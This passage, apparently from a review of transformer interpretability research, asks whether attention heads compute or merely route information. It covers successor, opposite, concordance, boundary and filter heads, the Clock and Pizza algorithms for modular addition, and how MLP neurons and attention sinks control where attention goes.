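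Kamath and colleagues also used QK attribution, which breaks an attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, to find out why these heads attend to "petit". Features for "opposite" at the current position and features for adjectives at "petit" both raise the score. When they suppressed the "opposite" features, "grand" became much less likely and the model began to predict words close in meaning to "petit", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect.

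The steering result shows that the model needs these features to get from "small" to "large". But the steering acts on where the heads attend, not on their OV circuits. The evidence that the heads themselves do the inverting comes from tracing effects between features on this one prompt. The heads might invert many adjectives, or they might store a list of pairs that includes "small" and "large".

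### Adding one because the examples do

If a prompt contains the sums 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3=, a model that follows the pattern should answer 7. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied how Gemma 2 9B does this.

Ye and colleagues propose that at each "=" in the examples, the model drafts the ordinary sum, such as 2. In their account, heads at the next token, 3, attend back to the "=" and detect the mismatch. At the final "=", later heads attend to the answers in the examples and write information that shifts the model's answer up by one. Ye and colleagues call these later heads function induction heads because they resemble induction heads but carry over an operation instead of a token.

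With 16 examples in the prompt, the model answered 86% of the problems correctly. Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with the outputs those heads produced when the examples were ordinary sums. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference.

To see what each head contributes, researchers added its output while the model processed prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where it would normally repeat the last number, $x$. One head raised the score of $x + 1$, another raised the scores of all digits above $x$, and others lowered the score of $x$ or $x - 1$. No single head supplied the whole operation, but the outputs of nine heads together shifted the answer by one.

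These heads attend to the answers 3 and 5 but write neither, so they do not copy tokens, though they could still be copying something else. Ye and colleagues searched for the attention heads involved, which leaves open whether an MLP at the example's answer compares the expected 2 with the actual 3. If so, the function induction heads would carry the result of the MLP's comparison, which would largely fit the common account.

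### Reading one word and writing another

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) looks for similar behaviour in long texts. In the paper's example, the answer to a question is "Yuki", and a head raises the score of "Yuki" while attending to "Eiffel Tower". Earlier searches for retrieval heads would miss this head because they were limited to heads that attend to the token the model then outputs.

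Gema and colleagues instead score a head by what it writes. Its contribution to the answer $y$ from position $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\; u_y^\top W_O v_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ is the value at that position and $u_y$ is the row of the output matrix for $y$. In one of their illustrations, a head with a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" contributes almost nothing to "Yuki", because its output is perpendicular to that row. Another head has a weight of only 0.08 but contributes 1.3. A head's final score is its contribution from the relevant passage minus its average contribution from an equally long stretch of other text.

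The test questions shared few or no words with the relevant passage, and the model's answers were scored from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the right answer. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3 8B lowered the overlap from 0.401 to 0, while disabling 50 heads chosen by the best earlier method lowered it only to 0.292. The model could still recall facts and do arithmetic without the 50 highest-scoring heads, so the damage was specific to retrieval.

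Disabling heads chosen by attention weights alone did less damage in this model (0.148), which suggests that what a head writes is informative. The order was reversed in Gemma 3 27B, where disabling 20 heads lowered the overlap to 0.118 when Gema and colleagues chose them by attention alone, but only to 0.369 when they used the full score.

This is good evidence that the heads matter for retrieval, but weaker evidence that they transform anything. Gema and colleagues disabled each head by replacing its queries with an average, which changes where the head attends but leaves its OV circuit intact. Also, "Eiffel Tower" describes only the token at that position, while the head reads the residual stream there, which includes what earlier layers have added. General knowledge about the Eiffel Tower would not lead a model to the name Yuki, so the name must come from the text. If an earlier head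 had already brought the name to that position, the later head would only have to copy it.

### The same head on other texts

Labels such as "successor head" come from particular tasks. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduce a tool for examining heads on a broad range of text and report that a head's general behaviour rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of line width had already identified a head that attends from one line break to an earlier one. The same head also attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". It attends strongly within years only if they fall between 1000 and 1986, a limit that would be hard to guess from a few examples.

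Another head, which picks the right option in multiple-choice questions, seems to attend more broadly to any content the model has marked as relevant, such as a correct answer. In all the examples that Luger and colleagues examined, its OV circuit just copies, as does the OV circuit of a head that matches rhymes at the ends of lines. Both heads are unusual in how they choose where to attend.

Pythia's successor head also does several things. It helps the model complete acronyms, such as by predicting "GS" after "Generalized Single Step Single Solve (", and it sometimes favours a later item in a series when the next one is wrong. To help with acronyms, the head must also write something other than the word it reads, so it transforms information in more than one way. The opposite heads could be less specialised than their name suggests, since Kamath and colleagues named heads by their role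 on the prompt being studied.

A few striking heads cannot show how much attention transforms information overall. Lan and colleagues found that only 12 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B favour the next item in a series. That count covers one kind of transformation, and the other heads may perform kinds that nobody has looked for.

### Is a fixed linear map only translation?

Someone who defends the functional claim can accept that successor heads exist but deny that they compute. A successor head is linear once its attention pattern is fixed, so by the strict definition it produces nothing new. It only changes the format, so that a direction that stood for "Monday" now stands for "Tuesday".

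The reply is correct, but "only translation" covers a great deal of what a model has to learn. A matrix that can turn Monday into Tuesday could as easily turn France into Paris. Nichani and colleagues' attention-only model stores its facts in such matrices, and the attribute-extracting heads of GPT-2 XL may do so too.

The same standard would also reduce the role of MLPs. An MLP's second matrix is linear too, and Meng and colleagues edited that matrix to change where the model says the Space Needle is. If a fact in that matrix counts as the MLP's contribution, then the successor head should also get credit for the fact that Tuesday follows Monday.

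Another version of the reply is that the first MLP, which prepares the head's input, computes the successor. Gould and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, a learned linear map that estimates what a model would predict from an intermediate layer. Applied to the first MLP's output, the lens gave the right successor less than 1% of the time. It tended to complete common phrases instead, predicting "time" after "first" and "morning" after "Sunday".

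This shows that the first MLP does not write the answer in a form that leads directly to the output. It doesn't show that the answer is absent, because the tuned lens estimates the most likely next word in general, while the head's matrix, which is also linear, does extract the successor. The first MLP and the head therefore each do part of the computation. The MLP gives "February", "second" and "32" a common feature, so one matrix can work for several series, and the head's matrix maps each item to the next.

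The argument so far has held the attention pattern fixed, but in a running model the pattern determines whether the matrix applies. Suppose a head can attend to two positions, the first token and "small". The first token always gets a score of 2 and has a value of zero. "Small" gets a score of 4 if the current position has an "opposite" feature and 0 otherwise. The OV circuit turns "small" into "large".

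When the "opposite" feature is present, the softmax gives "small" a weight of $e^4/(e^4 + e^2) = 0.88$, and the head writes 0.88 into the slot for "large". Without the feature, the weight is $1/(1 + e^2) = 0.12$, and the head writes 0.12. If the feature is present but "small" is not, the head writes nothing. No linear function of the two features can produce these results, because their separate effects add up to only 0.12, not 0.88. The matrix by itself translates, but the head as a whole combines information from two positions in a way that meets even the strict definition of computation.

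## Attention heads that compute by choosing where to look

Successor heads and opposite heads change the content they read. Other heads seem to encode their result in the attention weight. Such a head compares two positions and attends strongly only if they have a certain relationship. It can write the same vector every time, because the attention weight scales that vector and so indicates whether the relationship holds.

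### Attention scores as products of features

Write the vector at the current position $i$ as a sum of features $f_m$ with strengths $a_m$, and the vector at an earlier position $j$ as a sum of features $g_n$ with strengths $b_n$. The attention score is then

$$\frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \sum_{m,n} a_m\, b_n\, \frac{f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, g_n}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Each term multiplies the strength of a feature at one position by the strength of a feature at the other. The trained weights fix the fraction for each pair of features. An MLP neuron instead adds up features from a single position, and those features interact only through its activation function.

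Suppose the current word is a colour, and a head can attend to either the first token or a fruit named earlier in the text. The fruit has a feature of +1 if it is usually yellow and −1 if it is usually red, and the colour word has a feature of +1 for yellow and −1 for red. The fruit's attention score is 4 times the product of these two numbers, so a match scores +4 and a mismatch scores −4. The first token always scores 0, and its value vector is zero. The OV circuit writes the same "match" vector for every fruit.

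For a yellow banana or a red cherry, the softmax gives the fruit a weight of $e^4/(e^4+1) = 0.98$. For a red banana or a yellow cherry, the weight is $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+1) = 0.02$. The head therefore writes nearly all of the "match" vector when the color fits the fruit and almost none of it otherwise. Its output is essentially the parity of two bits, which no linear function can compute. Reversing the sign of the query matrix would make the head write the vector for mismatches instead.

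Rajaraman and colleagues' proof that one head cannot compute parity relies on each term in the head's output depending on at most one bit. The proof does not apply to this example because the query contains one of the two bits and the key contains the other.

Training readily produces heads that compare features in this way. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained single heads to find one of 16 items by two hidden properties and output its label. Most of the heads reached 99% accuracy. When the researchers swapped the parts of the correct item's key that encode the two properties with the same parts of another item's key, all the attention moved to the other item. Swapping random parts of the same size had much less effect.

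### Checking whether a statement is true

Kamath and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seem to work like the one in the fruit example. They told the model to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", and it answered "Yes". When they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No".

They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this. They traced the answers back through the model to a feature for plausible properties in the yellow prompt and a feature for discordant statements in the red one. Both features received strong inputs from general noun features and some banana features on the word "banana", but these inputs didn't differ between the prompts in a way that explained the two answers.

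The explanation was that one set of heads, the concordance heads, carried the inputs in the yellow prompt, while another set, the discordance heads, carried them in the red prompt. QK attribution traced this difference to the heads' attention scores. "Yellow" features in the query and "banana" features in the key raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads. "Red" features did the reverse.

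To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the yellow prompt and changed only the queries of these heads, strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", and the discordance heads attended to it more. At moderate strengths, this change flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No".

Scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head could also flip the answer, and scaling several heads strengthened the effect. The answer is therefore sensitive to these heads. But scaling can push an output beyond its usual range, so this result doesn't show that one head decides the answer in normal use.

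Flipping "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than flipping "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that the model outputs "Yes" only if all the checks succeed. A single clear mismatch might be enough to produce "No", just as a person can reject 24×4 = 1023331 without working out the product.

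The same heads seem to check sums. The model answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". The concordance heads attend more from "23" to the second number when the sum is right, and the discordance heads do so when it is wrong. Features in the query for numbers that are five apart interact with features in the key for "5" or "6".

Here the heads do only part of the arithmetic. An earlier component has already computed that 18 and 23 are five apart, so the heads only have to compare that gap with the second number. In the banana prompt, it is less clear where the knowledge is stored. The vector at "banana" may already contain something about yellow, or the QK circuit may itself have learned to pair bananas with yellow, in which case it would be storing a fact.

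Some evidence suggests that these heads check more than colours and sums. The matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ has mostly positive eigenvalues in the concordance heads, which roughly means that similar vectors get high scores, and mostly negative eigenvalues in the discordance heads. But Kamath and colleagues describe only two pairs of prompts and call their conclusion preliminary. They also leave open which properties the heads can check, and what the OV circuits use to produce the features for plausible and discordant statements.

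### Measuring the space left on a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), the archival version of a 2025 paper, is the most detailed study of heads that compare quantities. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. In one prompt, the limit is 50 characters, and the current line ends with "also called" and is 42 characters long. Adding "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters, which fits, but adding "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should predict a line break if the next word is "aluminum".

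The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to estimate these lengths. When Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

At each token, the residual stream represents how many characters the line contains so far. At each line break, it represents the width of the line that just ended. As these numbers increase, the vectors that represent them move along curves in a few dimensions. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in the average vectors for different character counts.

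Gurnee and colleagues describe a "boundary head" that compares the current character count with the line width. Its query depends on the count, and its key at the previous line break depends on the width. In the residual stream, the directions for the count and the width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the head applies its query and key matrices, the similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break as the current line approaches its limit.

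This comparison depends on the curves. If the model represented each number by the length of a vector in a fixed direction, the score would be proportional to the count times the width, which only grows as the line fills up. Suppose instead that a count of $i$ is a point on a circle at an angle of $2i$ degrees, and a width of $k$ is a point at $2k$ degrees. If the query matrix turns the count forward by 10 degrees, the score is proportional to

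$$\cos\big(2(i + 5 - k)^\circ\big)$$

This is highest at 45 characters for a width of 50 and at 75 characters for a width of 80, so one head can detect that five characters remain, whatever the width. The curves in the real model are more complicated than circles, but the principle is the same.

The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous. For example, one head writes about the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. The model therefore uses several heads, each responding most strongly at a different distance from the limit. Each head's output varies almost entirely along one direction, but their sum traces a curve in two dimensions that distinguishes all the relevant distances.

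Gurnee and colleagues checked that the model uses this estimate. When they removed the two dimensions from the residual stream, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the estimate with one for a different distance changed the probability of a line break in the "aluminum" prompt.

The boundary heads compute something by the strict definition, because their outputs peak at a particular number of characters from the limit. Adding an effect of the count to a separate effect of the width could not produce a peak at the same distance for every width. Finding the distance alone would not require this, since it is a linear function, the width minus the count, and a head could copy the width and leave the subtraction to a later layer.

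The rest of the task involves both comparison and addition. Many attention heads together build the curve that represents the character count. Near its end, the model represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a linear readout of the sum of the two vectors can determine whether the word fits. On real text, such a readout separates line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

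### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Small transformers can learn this task, and either attention or an MLP can do the essential multiplication, so the task is useful for comparing the two.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113. Given the input "a b =", the model had to produce the sum after the equals sign. The model trained on 30% of the possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right.

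The trained model places each number on several circles. On one circle, the number $a$ has the coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/113$. The sum of two numbers is then at the sum of their angles, and trigonometry gives its coordinates:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

On a 12-hour clock, with angles measured from the 12, 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1). The formulas give $0.5 \times 0 + 0.87 \times 1 = 0.87$ and $-0.87 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, which are the coordinates of 1 o'clock. The model's output layer scores each candidate answer $c$ by summing $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ over five circles, and the right answer scores highest.

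The only nonlinear part of this calculation is the four products. The query and key cannot supply them here, because the query comes from the equals sign and is the same for every pair of numbers. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads multiply at a later step, when the attention weight multiplies the value. Leaving out a similar term with sines, such a head gives $a$ a weight of about $0.5 + \alpha(\cos(wa) - \cos(wb))$, where $\alpha$ is a constant, and gives the rest to $b$. If it reads the cosine at each position, its output is

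$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\cos(wa) + \cos(wb)\big) + \alpha\big(\cos(wa) - \cos(wb)\big)^2$$

Expanding the square gives the term $-2\alpha\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$, which contains one of the products the model needs.

The computation comes from multiplying attention weights by values, and the softmax contributes little to it. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the softmax with its best linear approximation, the model's predictions improved slightly. Freezing the attention pattern would hide this multiplication, because the product would then be linear in the value.

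The other two heads just make the embeddings larger, but the MLP contributes to the calculation. Of its 512 neurons, 433 have activations that closely follow functions containing such products. Nanda and colleagues attribute the calculation to attention and the MLP together, so this model doesn't split moving information and computing between the two either.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared models like this one with models whose attention weights are constant. In the second kind, attention can only add the two embeddings, and the MLP has to do all the nonlinear work. The average of the two points is

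$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

This point lies on a line through the centre of the circle, at half the angle of the answer. To double the angle, the MLP can use the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. An MLP can easily compute absolute values because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the circle. They call the version with products the Clock algorithm.

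For 10 and 3, the average is (0.25, 0.07), which is at 15 degrees. Subtracting the absolute value of the second coordinate from that of the first gives 0.18. Doing the same after turning the axes by 45 degrees gives 0.09. Using these two results as coordinates gives the point (0.18, 0.09), which is at about 27 degrees. The nearest hour is 1, at 30 degrees.

The Pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. Models compensate by using several circles with different spacings. The constant-attention model got 32.8% of the sums right with only one of its circles and 91.4% with three.

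When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in this model's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. They also trained models whose attention mixed constant and learned weights. Models with mostly constant weights used Pizza, while those with mostly learned weights appeared to use Clock. In wider models, the switch to Clock required a larger share of learned weights.

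In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that learned attention leads to a different algorithm. They studied 703 models, including some with no attention, and found nearly the same representations with constant and learned attention. In both cases, the input to each MLP neuron was roughly a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, with no product terms. The same was true of the Clock and Pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

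If they are right, the MLP does the nonlinear computation even when attention could do it, as the common account predicts. But they trained their models on 90% of the pairs, rather than the 30% that Nanda and colleagues used, and penalized large weights much less. Their approximation could also miss weak product terms. A more direct test would be to fix a trained model's attention weights at one half for each number and see whether it still adds correctly.

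Models can learn modular addition without learned attention weights. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) cites a proof that an unweighted sum of the inputs is enough, and proposes that learned attention may delay generalisation by helping a model memorise particular pairs. The architecture therefore affects which layer can multiply, but this task does not require attention to do the multiplication.

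### Selecting items that meet a condition

Language models also have heads that test a list of items against a condition. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on prompts that list several items and then ask for one of a given type, such as a fruit. At the final colon, just before the model answers, certain heads in the middle layers attend to the fruit in the list.

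The researchers tested what these filter heads select by taking the heads' queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit and inserting them into a prompt that listed different items and asked for a vehicle. The heads then attended to the fruit in the new list. Evidently, the query carried the condition "is a fruit", and the keys contained the information needed to test it.

Changing one head often did not change the answer, because other heads compensated. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore selected a small set of heads by training a mask on examples with object types. They measured how often inserting the queries made the model prefer the item that met the new condition.

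| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86.3% |
| Person's profession | 83.6% |
| Country of a landmark | 57.6% |
| Person's nationality | 50.4% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4.1% |

The success rate for objects stayed near 80% with seven wrong items in the list. The queries also worked across languages and different ways of presenting the items. The failure on rhymes suggests that these heads test meaning rather than sound.

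The comparison seems to use only a small part of each query and key. Lee and colleagues applied their method to filter heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B and identified a few dimensions that encode the categories. This is consistent with the formula for the attention score, which multiplies a feature of the condition by a feature of the item.

Filter heads depend on earlier layers to supply those features. A head can test whether an apple is a fruit only if the vector at "apple" contains that information in a usable form. Sen Sharma and colleagues compare the earlier layers' role to the "map" step of a program, which prepares every item before the "filter" step selects some. Geva and colleagues found that early MLPs did much of this preparation in factual recall.

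If the question comes before the list, inserting queries at the end has much less effect. The model can then test each item as it reads the list and store a flag in the vector of any item that meets the condition. A later head only has to look for the flag, because an earlier component, which could be an attention head or an MLP, has already made the comparison.

### Is this still selection followed by copying?

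A defender of the functional claim can reply that all these heads still select a position and copy something from it. On this view, selecting a position is routing by definition, even if it requires multiplying features or testing a condition.

This is a reasonable description of filter heads. The model has to identify which item is the fruit, and a test determines which item the head delivers information from. That information supplies the answer, but treating attention as mere delivery would leave out the test, which is the step that solves the problem.

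The reply is less convincing for a head like the one in the fruit example. That head writes the same vector for every fruit, and a later layer can read off whether the colour matches from how much of that vector was written. The match was not linearly readable from the two original vectors, so producing it counts as computation, even if the same operation is also routing.

Researchers could distinguish the two cases by leaving the attention weights unchanged and replacing the value at each kind of position with its average over many prompts. In the fruit example, the head would still write 0.98 or 0.02 of the "match" vector, so its output would still contain the answer. A filter head would output an average item, and the model could no longer name the right fruit. The converse test would keep the values but fix the weights at their averages. The fruit head would then write the same amount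 for matches and mismatches, so its output would no longer contain the answer.

The boundary heads come closest to passing such a test, because their outputs vary almost entirely along one direction as the line fills up. It is less clear whether the concordance heads would pass. The similar "banana" features in both prompts suggest that the choice of head matters more than the content it reads, but the content was not identical. Kamath and colleagues' steering cannot resolve this, because changing where a head attends changes both how much it writes and what it copies.

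Researchers would also have to check whether an earlier layer has already computed the result. If one has marked "yellow" as the right colour for a banana, or an apple as an item that meets the condition, a head that attends to that mark is only reading the result.

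## MLP neurons that control where attention goes

An attention head weights positions by comparing query and key vectors, and earlier MLP layers have usually contributed part of what those vectors contain. An MLP can't move information between positions, but by changing a query or a key it can determine whether a later head moves information and from where. The clearest examples are MLP neurons that turn attention heads off.

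### How a neuron turns off a head

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so when no earlier word is relevant, the head still needs somewhere harmless to attend. In most language models, this is the first token. Ye and colleagues cite a finding that the first token receives almost 80% of all attention in the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The first token is often a special marker without any content. The marker has nothing before it to attend to, so its vector is the same in every text.

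Most heads write very little when they attend to the first token. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) report that the median head in a copy of GPT-2 medium writes a vector 19.4 times shorter for the first token than it does on average for other tokens.

Suppose a head can attend either to the first token, with a score of 0, or to a relevant word, with a score of 2. The softmax gives the word a weight of $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) = 0.88$. If a neuron adds 4 to the first token's score, the word's weight drops to $e^2/(e^2 + e^4) = 0.12$. The first token adds almost nothing to the head's output, so the output shrinks to about a seventh of its former size. If the head had been attending to several words, all their weights would shrink by the same factor.

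The neuron does this through the query. If its activation at the current position is $a$ and its outgoing weights are $w$, it adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream there. A later head's query matrix reads this vector, and the first token's score changes by

$$\frac{a\,(W_Q\, w)^\top k_1}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $k_1$ is the first token's key. Since $k_1$ never changes, one can estimate how strongly any neuron affects any later head from the weights and this one key. Gurnee and colleagues used a version of this product to find candidates. If it is positive, the neuron pushes attention towards the first token, which makes it an attention deactivation neuron. If it is negative, the neuron draws attention away from the first token and turns the head up.

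They then tested the candidates with path ablation, deleting one neuron's contribution from the input of one head at the current position and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They compared the head's attention to the first token, and the length of the vector it wrote, with and without that contribution. They used only positions in the second half of each text, because early positions have few tokens to attend to besides the first.

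In the main example, the neuron is in layer 4 and the head is in layer 5. When the neuron was active, deleting its contribution lowered the head's attention to the first token and made the head's output larger. The effect grew with the neuron's activation.

This is direct evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show how common it is. Gurnee and colleagues present six neuron-head pairs, three of which pair different neurons with the same head, and do not count how many such neurons exist. All six pairs come from one model with 98,304 neurons and 384 heads, even though the paper is about neurons that recur in different models. The experiment measured only the effect on the head, not whether the model's predictions changed.

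Sok and colleagues removed one head that attended to the first token, and the model lost little, which also fits the idea that attending to the first token turns a head off. Changing the attention mechanism can remove the need to use the first token this way. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) trained a small model on an artificial task with ReLU in place of the softmax, so the attention weights no longer had to sum to one. The model learned the task without concentrating attention on the first token.

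In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues gave language models another way to turn attention heads off, a gate that scales each head's output by an amount that depends on the current vector. Attention stopped concentrating on the first token, and the models predicted text about as well as before. Gates that didn't depend on the current vector didn't have this effect.

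### How MLPs make the first token attract attention

An attention sink is a token that attracts a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. In many models, the sink's vector contains a few massive activations, which are numbers hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. An early MLP often produces them.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) tested this in Llama 3 8B by deleting what the first MLP writes at the first token. The paper counts a head as a sink head if it gives the first token at least 30% of its attention on average. Normally 85% to 100% of the heads in the affected layers meet this standard, but none did after the deletion. In some other models, including Pythia 410M, the large numbers build up over several layers.

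Sun and colleagues worked out how the MLP produces such large numbers. In Llama 2 7B, the second MLP writes them, and an MLP near the end of the model cancels them by writing the opposite. Llama's gated MLP multiplies two linear readings of the same vector. For the few slots in question, both readings measure nearly the same direction $s$, so the MLP writes approximately

$$\lambda\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

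into each slot, where $\lambda$ is very large. Doubling the amount of $s$ in the vector therefore quadruples the output. Most tokens contain almost none of this direction and stay at an ordinary size.

The first token contains a lot of $s$ because of attention. It can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns its vector towards $s$. In the seven Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98% of all tokens developed massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can also develop them, because in some early heads these tokens attend mostly to themselves.

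*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports a similar interaction in a vision model. Attention in layers 9 and 10 determines which vectors the MLPs in layers 11 and 12 make very large.

Normalisation then makes it easy for later heads to attend to the first token. For example, dividing the vector (1000, 3, −2, 1) by its length gives about (1, 0.003, −0.002, 0.001), so the small entries nearly vanish. Every token with massive activations therefore has nearly the same normalised vector, and so nearly the same key. A head can learn queries that match this key when no other token is relevant.

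GPT-2 small uses a somewhat different mechanism. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced it to the vector that marks a token's place in the text. The first MLP turns the vector for position 1 into one with a few very large numbers. The resulting key matches a constant vector that GPT-2 adds to every query, so every position gives the first token a high score.

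In 40-token texts, tokens in the second half gave the first token 56% of their attention on average in most layers. When Ran-Milo and colleagues swapped the MLP's versions of the position vectors between positions 1 and 2, the first token kept only 6.2% of that attention. Swapping the original position vectors at the same point left 99%. The later heads therefore depend on the MLP's version of the position vector, not the original. But skipping every MLP still left about half of the attention, so the MLPs strengthen this attention sink but are not its only source.

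Sun and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the MLP layers. The sink ratio in the table measures how many heads concentrate on a sink.

| What each MLP layer was | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated MLP, as in Llama | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Ordinary two-matrix MLP with GeLU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| A single linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
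| Another attention layer | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

The model without MLPs formed sinks more readily than the standard one. MLPs create the sink in the Llama and Qwen models, but attention layers can also create it when a model has no MLPs. The last row also bears on whether only MLPs compute. Replacing every MLP with attention raised perplexity only a little, whereas replacing every MLP with a linear layer raised it much more, so the extra attention layers presumably took over some of the nonlinear computation.

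Researchers disagree about how sinks and massive activations are related. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that sinks consistently appear in the layers after massive activations begin, and argues that these activations, rather than the softmax, cause the sinks. That can't be true of every model, because when Sun and colleagues changed the normalisation, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 92 but the sink ratio fell only from 46% to 42%. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) agrees that certain MLPs produce the massive activations, but argues that an earlier explanation from the same year fits only a few models.

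### Any MLP output can change the routing

Sinks are a special case of something that can happen between any MLP and any later head. Suppose an MLP adds a vector $m$ to the residual stream at the current position. A later head's score for each earlier position $j$ then changes by

$$\frac{(W_Q\, m)^\top (W_K\, x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

if we set normalisation aside. If this change is the same for every $j$, the softmax cancels it and the attention pattern stays as it was. Otherwise attention moves towards the positions whose scores rose most. An MLP that writes at an earlier position instead changes that position's key, which can make it more or less attractive to every later position.

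In the "hot dog" model, suppose an MLP before the attention layer adds 1 to the *dog* slot at "dog". This raises the query from 1 to 2, the score for "hot" from 1.1 to 2.2, and the attention weight on "hot" from 0.75 to 0.90. The head now writes 1.8 into *hot-so-far* instead of 1.5, even though nothing about "hot" has changed.

Real models seem to use this route often. Filter heads rely on what earlier layers, probably including MLPs, have written about each item, and features that mark an answer as correct can attract attention to it. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) show in *BOS Summary* how strongly attention to a position depends on its contents. They edited the attention mask at one layer so that the first token could attend to the whole prompt, which made its vector depend on the text. Later heads then attended to it less and to the prompt more. An MLP that changed the same vector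 instead could have a similar effect.

Deactivation neurons are compatible with the functional claim. Each one transforms the vector at its own position, as an MLP should, and only the attention head moves information between positions. But routing includes determining how strongly information reaches a position, and these neurons help determine that.

This also makes the ablation results harder to interpret. Removing an MLP layer changes the queries and keys of later heads, so some of the damage may come from those heads attending to the wrong place.

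### Heads that switch on neurons

Attention heads also influence particular MLP neurons. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) studied next-token neurons, whose outgoing weights closely match the embedding of one token. When active, such a neuron raises that token's score.

For each of 200 such neurons in the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, they found the 20 prompts, out of 10,000, that activated it most. They took the dot product of each head's output with the neuron's incoming weights to measure how much the head helps activate the neuron. Some heads contributed strongly on only some of the prompts. One head helps activate the neuron for "as" after "available as early" and "reach as high", but not after "other kinds of work, such". For the "number" neuron, one head helps activate it in rankings ("debuted at number one") and another in identification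 ("passport number").

To check whether these patterns were real, Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active, then predict its activity on new prompts from the description alone. With 20 prompts per neuron, the average score was 0.575, only slightly better than the score of about 0.5 expected from guessing. GPT-4 did especially badly on heads that respond to repeated phrases, as induction heads do, because each prompt repeated a different phrase.

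Removing a head lowered the probability of the neuron's token more on prompts where the head had been active than on other prompts. The difference was statistically significant in all three sizes of GPT-2 tested, but small, perhaps because other heads did the same thing.

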